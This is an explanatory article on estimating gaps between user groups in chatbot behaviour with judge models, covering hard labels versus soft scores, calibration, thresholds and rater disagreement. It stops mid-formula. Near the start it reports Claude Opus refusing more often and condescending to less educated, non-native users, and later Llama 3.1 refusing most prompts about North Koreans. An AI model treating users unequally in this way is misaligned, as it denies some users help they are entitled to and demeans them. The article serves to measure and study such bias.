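# Hard labels or soft scores: estimating gaps between groups in AI behaviour with a judge model

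## Judge models, scores, thresholds and group gaps

An evaluation of bias in an AI system compares how the system behaves towards different groups of people. Researchers send the system the same requests on behalf of each group and count how often each group gets some unwelcome behaviour, such as a refusal or a patronising tone. They want to know the gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates.

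Researchers can label responses themselves instead of using a judge model. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three chatbots multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education and English as a second language, and 3.61% when there was no biography. The researchers then read the refusals themselves, looking for condescension or mockery. They found it in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users and less than 1% of its responses to highly educated users.

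Reading responses by hand is slow and expensive when an evaluation includes many thousands of them, so many evaluators use a second model to judge them. OpenAI, for example, uses GPT-4o to rate harmful stereotypes in answers to users with typically male and typically female names. The second model's mistakes add noise to the estimated gap between groups, and they can also shrink the gap, inflate it or occasionally reverse its sign. The size of the error depends partly on whether the evaluator converts the second model's scores to yes or no before comparing the groups.

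### One assistant, two sets of names

For example, an AI assistant might receive the same 1,000 ordinary requests twice, once from users with names in set A and once from users with names in set B, with nothing else changed. The assistant is the *evaluated model*, the system whose behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. A *judge*, which is a language model or trained classifier that labels or scores another model's responses, reads the 2,000 answers one at a time and rates each for a trait such as condescension or refusal. Because the judge never sees the two answers to a request together, the evaluator calculates the gap between the groups afterwards from the ratings.

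For each answer, the judge returns a *soft score*, a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator reads as the probability that the answer is condescending. Many evaluations then use a *threshold* to convert the score into a *hard label*, which is yes if the score is above the threshold and no otherwise. For example, Anthropic applies a threshold of 0.5 to its grader's probabilities in its test of political neutrality. Some judges output only the hard label.

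The *base rate* is the share of responses that truly show the behaviour. If it is 14% for the A names and 6% for the B names, the *true gap* is 8 percentage points. An evaluator with only a judge cannot observe the true gap but can estimate it with either the *hard gap* or the *soft gap*. The hard gap is the difference between the groups in the share of hard yeses, and the soft gap is the difference in their mean soft scores.

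In practice, the standard for a "true" gap is human judgement. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that human labellers agree, or that some protocol settles their disagreements, and take the resulting labels as ground truth. That assumption may not hold for a behaviour like condescension. Under this standard, the true gap is the one careful human readers would report, and a judge model can do no better than match them.

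### Reading the judge's errors off a table

With the threshold at 0.4, let the judge's hard labels compare with the human labels as follows, over both sets of names together.

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: condescending | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Human: not condescending | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |
| Total | 190 | 1,810 | 2,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the judge labels yes, here 100 of 200, or 0.50. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it labels no, here 1,710 of 1,800, or 0.95. *Youden's J* is their sum minus 1, here 0.45. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that is as likely to label a harmless answer yes as a condescending one, whatever its overall accuracy.

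J is a stricter measure than accuracy. The judge in the table agrees with the humans on 1,810 of 2,000 answers, or 90.5%, but a judge that always answered no would agree on 90% and have a J of 0.

The judge also seems to count well overall, labelling 9.5% of the answers condescending where the humans label 10%. But it underestimates the gap between the groups, even if it finds 50% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers whichever name is on the request. Among the 1,000 answers to A names, it finds 70 of the 140 true cases and wrongly flags 43 of the 860 others, for a total of 113 yeses. Among the 1,000 answers to B names, it finds 30 of 60 and wrongly flags 47 of 940, for a total of 77. The hard gap is therefore 11.3% minus 7.7%, or 3.6 points, while the true gap is 8 points. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, work through exactly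 these error rates for a classifier that looks for appeals to human values in party manifestos and news articles.

The total can be nearly right while the gap is badly wrong because the two kinds of error feed on different answers. Misses can only occur among true cases, and false alarms only among the rest. Group A has more true cases, so it loses more yeses to misses; group B has more harmless answers and picks up more false alarms. For either group, the expected share of yeses is

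base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity).

Lee and colleagues use this relation to show that an imperfect judge overstates rates below a crossing point and understates rates above it. The crossing point depends on the judge's error rates. For a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, it is 75%. For the judge of condescension, it is about 9%, which lies between the two groups' true rates. The measured rate is therefore 7.7% for B, whose true rate is 6%, and 11.3% for A, whose true rate is 14%, so the groups look more alike than they are. The hard gap is 45% of the true gap, and this ratio equals J whenever the error rates are the same in both groups.

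How good are real judges? It depends a great deal on what they have to detect. *Refusal* is a fairly crisp category. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) had two language models label whether chatbots fulfilled a request when the identities in it changed places, and checked the labels against a human expert on 1,540 responses. Both judges reached a Cohen's kappa above 0.89, where kappa is agreement corrected for chance and 1 is perfect. (One kappa across all identities cannot show, though, whether the few remaining errors pile up on some of them.)

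Judges did much worse at grading exam answers in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), where two judges graded two models' answers to mathematics and biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Youden's J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 and varied with the model being evaluated. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers to the same questions. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's J once and reuse it for every model, or assume that it is the same for two groups of users.

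### Calibration, pooled and within groups

Thresholding discards information. An answer scored 0.41 and one scored 0.95 both become a yes, while one scored 0.39 becomes a no. The obvious alternative is to average the scores, but this requires them to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of the responses scored 0.3 show the behaviour, and likewise for every other score. An evaluator can check this by sorting responses into bands of similar score and comparing each band's mean score with its share of true cases. Here is that check for the same 2,000 answers.

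| Score band | Mean score | Answers | Condescending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0.025 | 1,570 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.25 | 240 | 60 | 25% |
| Above 0.4 | 0.53 | 190 | 100 | 53% |

The mean scores match the shares, so the judge is well calibrated on this pool. Its mean score over all 2,000 answers is 0.10, which equals the base rate and is a more accurate estimate than the hard labels gave. But this is only *pooled calibration*, which means the match holds over all the answers together, regardless of group. *Within-group calibration* requires the same match in each group separately, and it fails here.

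| Mean score | Answers to A names | Condescending | Answers to B names | Condescending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 759 | 28 (3.7%) | 811 | 12 (1.5%) |
| 0.25 | 128 | 42 (33%) | 112 | 18 (16%) |
| 0.53 | 113 | 70 (62%) | 77 | 30 (39%) |

In every band the score is too low for the A names and too high for the B names. The judge scores condescending answers the same way whichever group received them, and does the same for harmless answers, so the mismatch comes from the base rates. An answer that scores 0.25 is ambiguous, and a quarter of such answers in the pool are condescending. Condescension is more common in answers to the A names, so the share is above a quarter for them and below a quarter for the B names.

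If each answer gets its band's mean score, the A names average 11.1% and the B names 8.9%, a soft gap of 2.2 points. The true gap is 8 points and the hard gap was 3.6, so averaging well-calibrated scores gives a worse estimate here than using hard labels. If the scores had been calibrated within each group (0.33 rather than 0.25 for the middle band of A answers, and so on), each group's mean score would have equalled its base rate and the soft gap would have been 8 points.

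A more extreme judge might give every answer a score of 0.10, regardless of content. If 10% of the answers are condescending, pooled calibration is perfect, but the soft gap is zero. Pooled calibration guarantees only that the scores are right on average over the pool. How well they distinguish one answer from another is a separate property. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (Kurbucz, 2026) calls this property sharpness and defines it as how close the scores lie to 0 and 1.

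Let Y be 1 for a condescending answer and 0 otherwise, let s be the soft score, and let G be the group. Pooled calibration means E[Y | s] = s, and within-group calibration means E[Y | s, G] = s. Within-group calibration implies pooled calibration, but the tables show that the converse is false. Kurbucz similarly distinguishes "marginal" from "conditional" calibration, although the score there predicts a person's group rather than a model's behaviour. Kurbucz warns that an off-the-shelf classifier may well satisfy only the weaker condition, and that analysts should test for the stronger one on labelled data. Yeste and Rosso had this problem with real text. The differences between manifestos and news still shrank when they averaged their classifier's probabilities after recalibrating them on labelled sentences from the whole corpus.

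### Does averaging repair the gap?

For the two sets of names, the hard gap understates the true gap by more than half, and averaging the scores does not correct it. This happens because the judge errs at equal rates for both groups and its scores are calibrated only on the pool. A judge with another pattern of errors can give quite different results, so an evaluator comparing two groups needs to know whether the hard gap understates the true gap, by how much, and whether averaging the scores corrects it.

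A model that talks down to some of its users can appear fair if an evaluation underestimates the gap between groups. Overestimating the gap can lead developers to work on a bias that is smaller than it looks or does not exist.

Both mistakes occur in published measurements. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) asked three chatbots how they would feel about, for instance, renting a room to a person of a given nationality and mental health history. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Four judges then rated whether responses were biased. Two flagged nearly everything. The other two mostly passed refusals as unbiased, so including refusals lowered the measured disparity. The Mistral judge flagged responses about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as those about Americans when refusals were left out, and 3.78 times as often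 when they were included. Its misses are concentrated in the North Korean group because that group gets most of the refusals.

In Yeste and Rosso's data, human experts found appeals to the value of "stimulation" (excitement, novelty, challenge) in 6.9% of manifesto sentences and 2.1% of news sentences, a gap of 4.8 points. The classifier inflated this gap to 8.5 points when its threshold was set to maximise macro-F1, a standard accuracy score that balances missed labels against false ones. Gemma-2-9B, a language model that labelled the same sentences from a few examples, reversed the gap, with the value 3.2 points more common in news. Mistral Large's raw labels also reversed a gap on Fiedler's mathematics questions, this time between two evaluated models. The models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the labels showed a difference of 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

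## Deciding what the gap is a gap in

In the example of the two sets of names, every answer was either condescending or not. That description fits refusals better, because a chatbot usually either declines a request or carries it out, but it can be slightly or very condescending. So before choosing a judge or a threshold, an evaluator has to decide what to compare between the groups. There are three main candidates.

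The evaluator may want the share of responses that show a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal. If Y is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the gap between groups A and B is P(Y = 1 | A) − P(Y = 1 | B). For a graded trait, the evaluator may want the mean severity. If T is the severity of a response on some scale, the gap is E[T | A] − E[T | B]. If the evaluator cares only about the bad cases, the quantity of interest may be the share of responses whose severity reaches a cutoff c. The gap is then P(T ≥ c | A) − P(T ≥ c | B).

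The effect of a threshold depends on the target. A refusal score of 0.4 means that the judge is unsure whether the chatbot refused, not that the chatbot refused 40% of the request. Labelling that response "no" turns the doubt into a possible error. If the target is mean severity, the evaluator has no reason to use a threshold, which would only discard the difference between mild and bad cases. If the target is the share of responses above a certain severity, the threshold is part of the target's definition, because the evaluator must decide what counts as serious before counting how often a chatbot is seriously condescending.

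### The same two groups at different cuts

Suppose that severity follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, and that group A's mean is 0.2 standard deviations higher than group B's. Suppose also that the judge measures every response's severity exactly. The gap in mean severity is then 0.2 standard deviations, but the gap in shares depends on the cut.

| Cut, in standard deviations above B's mean | B above the cut | A above the cut | Gap in points | A's share ÷ B's share |
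|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (midway between the means) | 46.0% | 54.0% | 8.0 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 5.3 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.26% | 0.12 | 1.89 |

The gap falls from 8.0 points to 1.3 without any judge error. The shift changes a share only by moving responses across the cut, and a bell curve has many responses near its middle and few in its tail. For a small shift, the gap is roughly the size of the shift times the height of the curve at the cut. In the middle, that is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8 points.

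The ratios in the last column show the opposite trend. At the cut of 2, group A gets seriously condescending answers 58% more often than group B, compared with 17% more often at the middle cut. The bias will therefore seem to shrink among the worst answers if an evaluator reports differences, but to grow if they report ratios.

If the groups also differ in spread, the gap can change sign depending on the cut. If group A's mean is still 0.2 higher but its standard deviation is 0.8 instead of 1, its share of answers above the midway cut is 9.0 percentage points higher than the other group's, and its share above the cut of 2 is 1.1 points lower. Group A's users then get more condescension on average but fewer of the most condescending answers.

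Education researchers have argued about this for years. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, American schools had to report the percentage of pupils who scored above a "proficient" mark. In *The Problem With "Proficiency"*, Andrew Ho (2008) showed that gaps between groups of pupils, and trends in those gaps, depend on where the mark is set. The same can happen between two versions of a chatbot. If a new version lowers severity by one standard deviation for everyone, the gap at the midway cut drops from 8.0 points to 4.8, although the distance between the groups has not changed. Ho also objected that the statistic rewards schools only for gains near the mark. A developer with a similar target could meet it by softening the answers just above the cut and leaving the worst ones unchanged.

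An older complaint about hard labels is that they discard information. Statisticians call converting a continuous measurement into two classes *dichotomisation*. Jacob Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that cutting one of two correlated normal variables at its mean reduces their correlation to about 80% of its original size. Robert MacCallum and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, found that the practice was common in psychology and that the usual justifications for it were weak. To detect a difference between the two groups in the table, an evaluator who compares shares at the midway cut needs about 1.6 times as many responses as one who compares means, and about 6.5 times as many at the cut of 2.

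These are good arguments against turning a graded score into a yes-or-no label out of habit, but they don't show that mean severity is always the better target. A mean treats the steps of the scale as equal, so five answers rated 1 weigh as much as one answer rated 5. If mild condescension does no harm and serious condescension drives people away, the target should be the share of serious cases, which the mean may hide. An evaluator who wants that share can describe the cutoff in words, fix it before looking at the gap, and also report the gap at neighbouring cutoffs.

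### Ratings and decisions about the same applicants

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) shows how much the choice matters with real models by comparing several targets on the same material. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent five models 40,726 prompts in total, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. The models gave these answers themselves, so no judge was involved.

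The reversal did not appear. In the main comparison, Black job applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), and their shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower (−0.5 to +0.2). None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. After adding 12,000 ranked slots, the researchers could also rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the biggest one in the aid study, but they could not do so in lending or triage.

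Still, the rating and the decision do not quite match. The rating difference is about 0.04 standard deviations. If a model shortlisted everyone whose rating passed a fixed threshold, and ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would add about 1.6 percentage points to the shortlisting rate, which was 56% overall. The interval for decisions excludes a gain that large. The true shift may be closer to zero, which the interval for ratings allows, or few applicants may have been near the threshold. The study had only twelve base profiles per domain, and a change of name can't alter a yes-or-no decision about somebody who is clearly qualified or clearly not.

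### How Anthropic and OpenAI score political bias

Two companies that test their chatbots for political bias measure different things. Anthropic describes its test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) and gives the scoring rules in the code repository for its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. The company sent each chatbot 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair on one contested topic from opposing sides, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the answers. For even-handedness, the grader reads both answers and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". Anthropic counts a pair as even-handed if the grader assigns "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5, and reports the percentage of such pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

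This percentage is not a gap between groups in the sense used so far. The score would be the same whether the other 34% of Llama 4's pairs all favoured one side or were split evenly between the two. It is still reasonable to measure, since a chatbot that treats conservatives worse on one topic and liberals worse on the next isn't even-handed either. But anyone who wants to know which side does worse also needs a signed gap.

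Anthropic measures refusals and hedging (how far an answer brings in opposing views) on five-point scales. It adds up the grader's probabilities for ratings of 4 and 5, averages the result over the two answers in a pair, and again applies a threshold of 0.5. The line between 3 and 4 defines what counts as hedging, while the 0.5 threshold only discards the grader's uncertainty. If every answer had a well-calibrated 40% chance of a 4 or 5, the hedging rate would be 40%, but the percentage after thresholding would be zero. Because Anthropic averages over both sides of each pair, these percentages can't be used to tell whether one side gets more refusals or more hedging.

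The 0.5 threshold isn't a neutral default either. To check its Claude grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample. GPT-5 stated a rating because its token probabilities were not available. Anthropic then adjusted Claude's thresholds to match GPT-5's ratings as closely as possible. It kept 0.5 for refusals and even-handedness but lowered the threshold to 0.1 for hedging. Lowering it would have made little difference unless many answers scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the published results count all of those as unhedged. The published hedging rates (46% for Claude Opus 4.1, 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 31% for Llama 4) therefore depend a good deal on the threshold.

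OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses mean severity instead. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking then graded the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage or stating political opinions as its own. The final score measures how biased an answer is, from 0 to 1, where 1 means very biased. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the answer is moderately biased, whereas on Anthropic's scale it means that the grader is undecided. It is natural to average scores like OpenAI's, and the company compares those averages. Charged liberal questions raised the score more than charged conservative ones did, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

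Under OpenAI's strict rubric, even the example answers that its staff wrote to demonstrate objectivity scored above zero. A constant offset like this cancels when an evaluator subtracts one group's mean from another's, but not when the evaluator calculates a percentage change. If a perfect answer scored 0.03, a fall from 0.10 to 0.07 would reduce the score by 30%, but would reduce the avoidable part, the amount above 0.03, by 43%.

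OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show any signs of political bias. This share depends on the cutoff score above which a response counts as biased, which the company does not state. The figure is also low partly because few users ask about politics. An earlier OpenAI study of users' names, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), also reported a share, finding that less than 1% of the differences that a name made to ChatGPT's answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

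Anthropic still tests for political bias. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, has a section on it. The 0.5 rule described here dates from November 2025.

### Cutting a rating that matches the mean

If the target is a share above a severity cut, applying the same cut to the judge's ratings can give a badly wrong estimate, as Lyu and Thompson (2026) found in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*. They used a survey in which American workers rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations, on a scale from 1 (start again from scratch) to 9 (superior without any edits). A rating of 7 meant that the response was just good enough to use as it stood, and the target was the share of responses rated 7 or higher.

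On 4,501 test ratings, the workers found 61.1% of responses acceptable. Lyu and Thompson compared this with the acceptance shares of 33 judge configurations, each combining a model from one of six families with a prompt and settings. The judges' shares ranged from 3.0%, for Claude Opus 4.7, to 97.9%, for a Llama model that gave nearly everything an 8. The median was 43.9%.

Most of these judges could tell better responses from worse ones to some extent. Of the 33 configurations, 25 agreed with the workers on at least 60% of the pairs where a worker preferred one response, compared with 50% by chance. But a judge can rank responses correctly and still be far off on the share accepted. If a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, they agree on the order, but the worker accepts three of the summaries and the judge accepts none.

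Matching the workers' average rating does not solve the problem. One configuration of GPT-OSS-120B had a mean only 0.12 points above the workers' mean, closer than any other judge's. But its ratings varied less than the workers' and bunched near the cut, so it accepted 78.4% of the responses, 17.3 percentage points too many.

Lyu and Thompson then used the workers' ratings to correct the judges, testing each correction on tasks they had not used to fit it. The errors below are in percentage points of the acceptance share, over the 32 configurations with nearly complete data.

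| Treatment of the judge's ratings | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the raw ratings at 7 | 24.0 | 58.1 |
| Shift them to the workers' mean, then cut at 7 | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Calibrate them to predict the workers' mean rating, then cut at 7 | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Calibrate them to predict the probability of a 7 or higher, then average | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Ignore the judge and use the workers' share on other tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 |

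Calibrating a judge to the mean rating and then applying the cut to its predictions fails because the predictions vary less than the ratings. Suppose a judge cannot tell certain responses apart, and workers rate 60% of them 8 and the rest 4. The best prediction of the mean is 6.4 for every response. This is below the cut of 7, so the cut rejects them all, although the workers accept 60%. A judge calibrated to predict acceptance scores each response 0.6, and the average of those scores is the correct acceptance rate. So when a cut defines the target, the evaluator should apply it to the human ratings and average the judge's probabilities without cutting them.

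The last row of the table shows how little this proves. A constant gets the overall share right but would put every gap at zero, like the judge that scores every answer 0.10. These judges were not much more informative than the constant. After calibration, the best of them explained 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. Lyu and Thompson also sorted 307 occupations by whether workers accepted more than half of the responses. Two of the more lenient judges disagreed with the workers on about 31% of the occupations, as did a rule that classified every occupation as acceptable.

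The choice of judge also depends on the target. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly picked a judge on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. The average error in the acceptance share was 10.5 points when they picked the judge with the best ordering and 5.8 points when they picked the one with the most accurate share. Picking the judge with the most accurate mean gave the largest error, 17.3 points, because it selected GPT-OSS every time.

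One of their experiments bears on comparisons between groups. They took a fine-tuned judge that rated responses one at a time and had it rate all the responses to a task together, with a few worked examples. Its correlation with individual workers' ratings rose from 0.214 to 0.263, but its correlation with the average rating of each occupation fell from 0.254 to 0.087. The same pattern appeared with a second set of tasks and workers, though the occupation averages are imprecise because most rest on few ratings. The judge seems to have ranked the responses within each batch, which leaves little information about whether one batch is better than another. A bias evaluator who put all the answers to A names in one batch and all the answers to B names in another could miss a gap between the groups for the same reason.

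### Floors, ceilings and the size of a point

Mean severity doesn't require choosing a cut, but it depends on the rating scale. Most scales have a lowest and a highest rating, so a judge that is equally harsh to both groups can look biased. Suppose that human readers rate the answers to A names 5 out of 5 for condescension and the answers to B names 3, and that a judge adds one point wherever the scale allows. The B answers rise to 4, but the A answers stay at 5 because there is no 6, and the measured gap falls from 2 points to 1. An auditor who compares the judge with the humans finds an error of one point for group B and none for group A, and may conclude that the judge is biased against B, even though it would have raised both groups' ratings equally on a longer scale.

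*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated answers. Each personal attribute contributed a fixed amount to an initial score, whatever the other attributes were. The simulation then rounded each score to the nearest valid answer and clipped it to the ends of the scale. A test for interactions, cases in which the effect of one attribute depends on another, should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when there are none. In 19 of 20 settings, the rate was significantly higher. The test was working properly, because fitting the scores to the scale had created interactions in the answers.

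Judges also differ in how they use the ends of a scale. *CoMPASS (2026)*, a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users to become attached to them, compares conversations that invite such behaviour with controls that do not. Two judges ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But Judge B rarely gave a 0, even to responses that Judge A rated as keeping a proper distance. The controls therefore averaged 0.289 under Judge A and 1.207 under Judge B, which left much less room on Judge B's scale for the other conversations to score higher. The effect was negative in one of the 24 detailed comparisons under Judge A and in eight under Judge B. These reversals were concentrated in the Claude models, whose control scores had been the lowest.

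Ratings can cluster at the top of the scale in the same way. In tests with GPT-5-mini in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), the judge gave the top rating to 82.1% of 2,284 answers on a scale from 1.0 to 2.0. On a scale from 0.74 to 8.74, the top rating was still the most common, but only 25.6% of the answers received it. When four-fifths of the answers get the top rating, almost any gap between groups has to come from the remaining fifth.

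Even away from the ends of the scale, a one-point difference may mean more from one judge than from another. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares ratings of program code before and after a language model tidied it up. A judge and a human rater largely agreed on the ranking, but the judge's before-and-after gap was 2.8 times as large as the human's. This result rests on one rater and 20 pairs, and either the judge or the rater could be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, has similar evidence from 110,571 model calls. The judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although their differences in severity were the largest effect in the audit. An evaluator who reports a gap in mean severity needs to check the judge's gap against a human one, because a good correlation is little guide to the gap's size.

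### When human readers disagree

A response may have no single true label or severity for a trait like condescension. Some readers will find "Don't worry, this is easier than it looks" kind and others will find it patronising, and one reader may find both views defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where the criteria allow several reasonable interpretations, so that more than one rating is correct. Most rating tasks still make the rater pick a single answer. People and models may pick differently in these cases, and Guerdan and colleagues show that this can heavily bias the validation of a judge model.

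Ambiguity can also create a gap. Suppose 20% of answers to A names and 10% of answers to B names could reasonably be labelled either "condescending" or "not condescending", and human readers and the judge agree on all the others. If the humans label every ambiguous answer "not condescending" and the judge labels every one "condescending", the judge's gap is 10 points larger than the humans'.

In Anthropic's test, the two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces the difference to what each grader accepted as even-handed. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

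Evaluators often settle disagreements by majority vote, which sets a threshold of 0.5 on the share of readers who object. Suppose that 30 of every 100 answers to A names and 10 of every 100 answers to B names would each draw objections from 40% of readers, and that nobody objects to the rest. By majority vote, no answer is condescending and the gap is zero. The chance that a randomly chosen reader objects to a randomly chosen answer is 12% for A and 4% for B, a gap of 8 points. If an answer counts as condescending once a quarter of readers object to it, the gap is 20 points. The evaluator has to choose one of these as the "true" gap before measuring a judge's error.

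Disagreement between readers matters even when severity has a definite value that they perceive imprecisely. Their errors cancel in a mean score but not in the share of responses above a cut. Suppose each response in the example of the two bell curves has a single human rating, with random error as large as the real variation in severity. The gap at the midway cut shrinks from 8.0 points to 5.6, while the gap at the cut of 2 grows from 1.3 points to 2.3, because the errors push many moderate responses over that cut. Lyu and Thompson had only one worker's rating for each response, so, as they note, they cannot tell whether the worker or the judge is responsible for a given disagreement. With several ratings per response, an evaluator can at least estimate how much the readers vary.

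## When the judge errs at the same rates in every group

A judge has *equal error rates* if its scores for condescending answers have the same distribution for the A names and the B names, and so do its scores for harmless answers. This is the simplest assumption about a judge, and the judge in the earlier example satisfied it. For a yes-or-no behaviour, it makes the hard gap and the soft gap fixed fractions of the true gap, so an evaluator can work out which one understates the true gap more.

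### Hard labels multiply the gap by J

With p for a group's base rate, the formula for the judge's expected share of yeses rearranges to

(1 − specificity) + J × p.

The first term is the share of yeses that the judge would produce in a group with no true cases. It is the same for both groups and cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

hard gap = J × true gap.

The formula implies that the expected hard gap has the right sign as long as J is positive, and that groups with equal base rates get equal expected shares of yeses. With several groups, all the gaps shrink by the same factor, so a gap twice as large as another still looks twice as large.

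Economists derived this result for survey data. *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting* (Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, 1998) considers yes-or-no outcomes with recording errors. Let α₀ be the chance that a true no is recorded as a yes, and α₁ the chance that a true yes is recorded as a no. A marginal effect is the change in the probability of a yes when some characteristic changes. If neither α₀ nor α₁ depends on a person's characteristics, every marginal effect shrinks to 1 − α₀ − α₁ times its true value, a result restated in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2014). If the characteristic is membership of group A rather than group B, the marginal effect is the gap. Sensitivity is 1 − α₁ and specificity is 1 − α₀, so 1 − α₀ − α₁ is J.

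*Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) reports simulations in which misclassifying as little as 2% of outcomes caused significant bias, even in large samples. Those simulations used probit and logit models, which don't estimate a plain difference in shares. Errors of 2% in each direction shrink that difference by only 4%. But if an evaluator compares odds, as a logit model does, and the true rates are 3% and 1%, the same errors reduce the odds ratio from 3.1 to 1.7, because false alarms then make up a large part of the yeses in both groups.

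Computer scientists met this problem when they began using classifiers to count things. George Forman of Hewlett-Packard Labs wanted to track quantities such as monthly influenza cases. His paper *Quantifying counts and costs via classification* (2008) warned that an imperfect classifier can substantially bias the estimated share. Yeste and Rosso credit Forman with the formula for the shrunken gap. Machine-learning researchers write the shrinkage factor as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. They call the underlying condition *prior probability shift*, meaning that only the base rate changes from one group to the next.

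Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, apply the formula to judge models and conclude that evaluators should choose judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2. In one of their examples, two judges look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations. Judge A found 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless responses. Judge B found 57% and passed 92%. Judge B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and a higher F1, but Judge A has a higher J (0.61 against 0.49). An 8-point gap would therefore be measured as 4.9 points with Judge A and 3.9 with Judge B.

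Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges that each ranked five models by violation rate. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the one that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% when choosing by accuracy and 61.7% when choosing by F1. Unlike Fiedler's exam-grading judges, each simulated judge had the same error rates for all five models.

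The guarantee about the sign also holds only when there are two labels. In reviewing the epidemiological literature, Fosgate (2006) notes in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* that equal error rates can distort a comparison in either direction when there are more than two categories. Suppose 20% of the answers to A names and 10% of the answers to B names are severely condescending, and another 10% in each group are mildly condescending. If the judge labels half of the severe answers "mild" and makes no other mistakes, the mild category rises to 20% for A and 15% for B, a 5-point gap where the true rates are equal.

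### Why random error cancels in a severity rating but not in a label

Many researchers learn that random error in an outcome doesn't bias a comparison of means, and Hausman gives the standard argument. If a measured outcome is the true outcome plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to everything else, the error only makes estimates less precise. Suppose a judge rates severity on an open-ended scale and is randomly a point too high or a point too low. With enough answers, its ratings will still give the right gap in mean severity.

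The argument fails for a yes-or-no label because misses occur only among true cases and false alarms only among the rest, so the error must depend on the truth. The condescension judge's average error is −0.50 on condescending answers and +0.05 on harmless ones. Moving one percentage point of a group's answers from harmless to condescending therefore lowers the group's average error by 0.55 points. The A names have 8 more points of condescending answers, so the hard gap is 0.55 × 8 = 4.4 points smaller than the true gap of 8.

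Meyer and Mittag derive a more general formula that doesn't assume equal error rates. For two groups, the error in the hard gap is the difference between their balances, where a group's balance is its false alarms minus its misses, as a share of all the group's answers. The A names have 4.3% false alarms and 7% misses, a balance of −2.7 points. The B names have 4.7% and 3%, a balance of +1.7 points. The hard gap is therefore wrong by −4.4 points. It would be right if the balances were equal, but they never are when an imperfect judge has the same error rates in both groups and the base rates differ.

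### Averaged scores multiply the gap by D

A soft score is a continuous number, so the harmless kind of error might seem to apply to it. But the soft score stands in for a yes-or-no truth, and averaging it shrinks the gap too. Let D be the mean score of true cases minus the mean score of non-cases. With equal error rates, these two means are the same in every group, so a group with base rate p has a mean score of

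(mean score of non-cases) + D × p,

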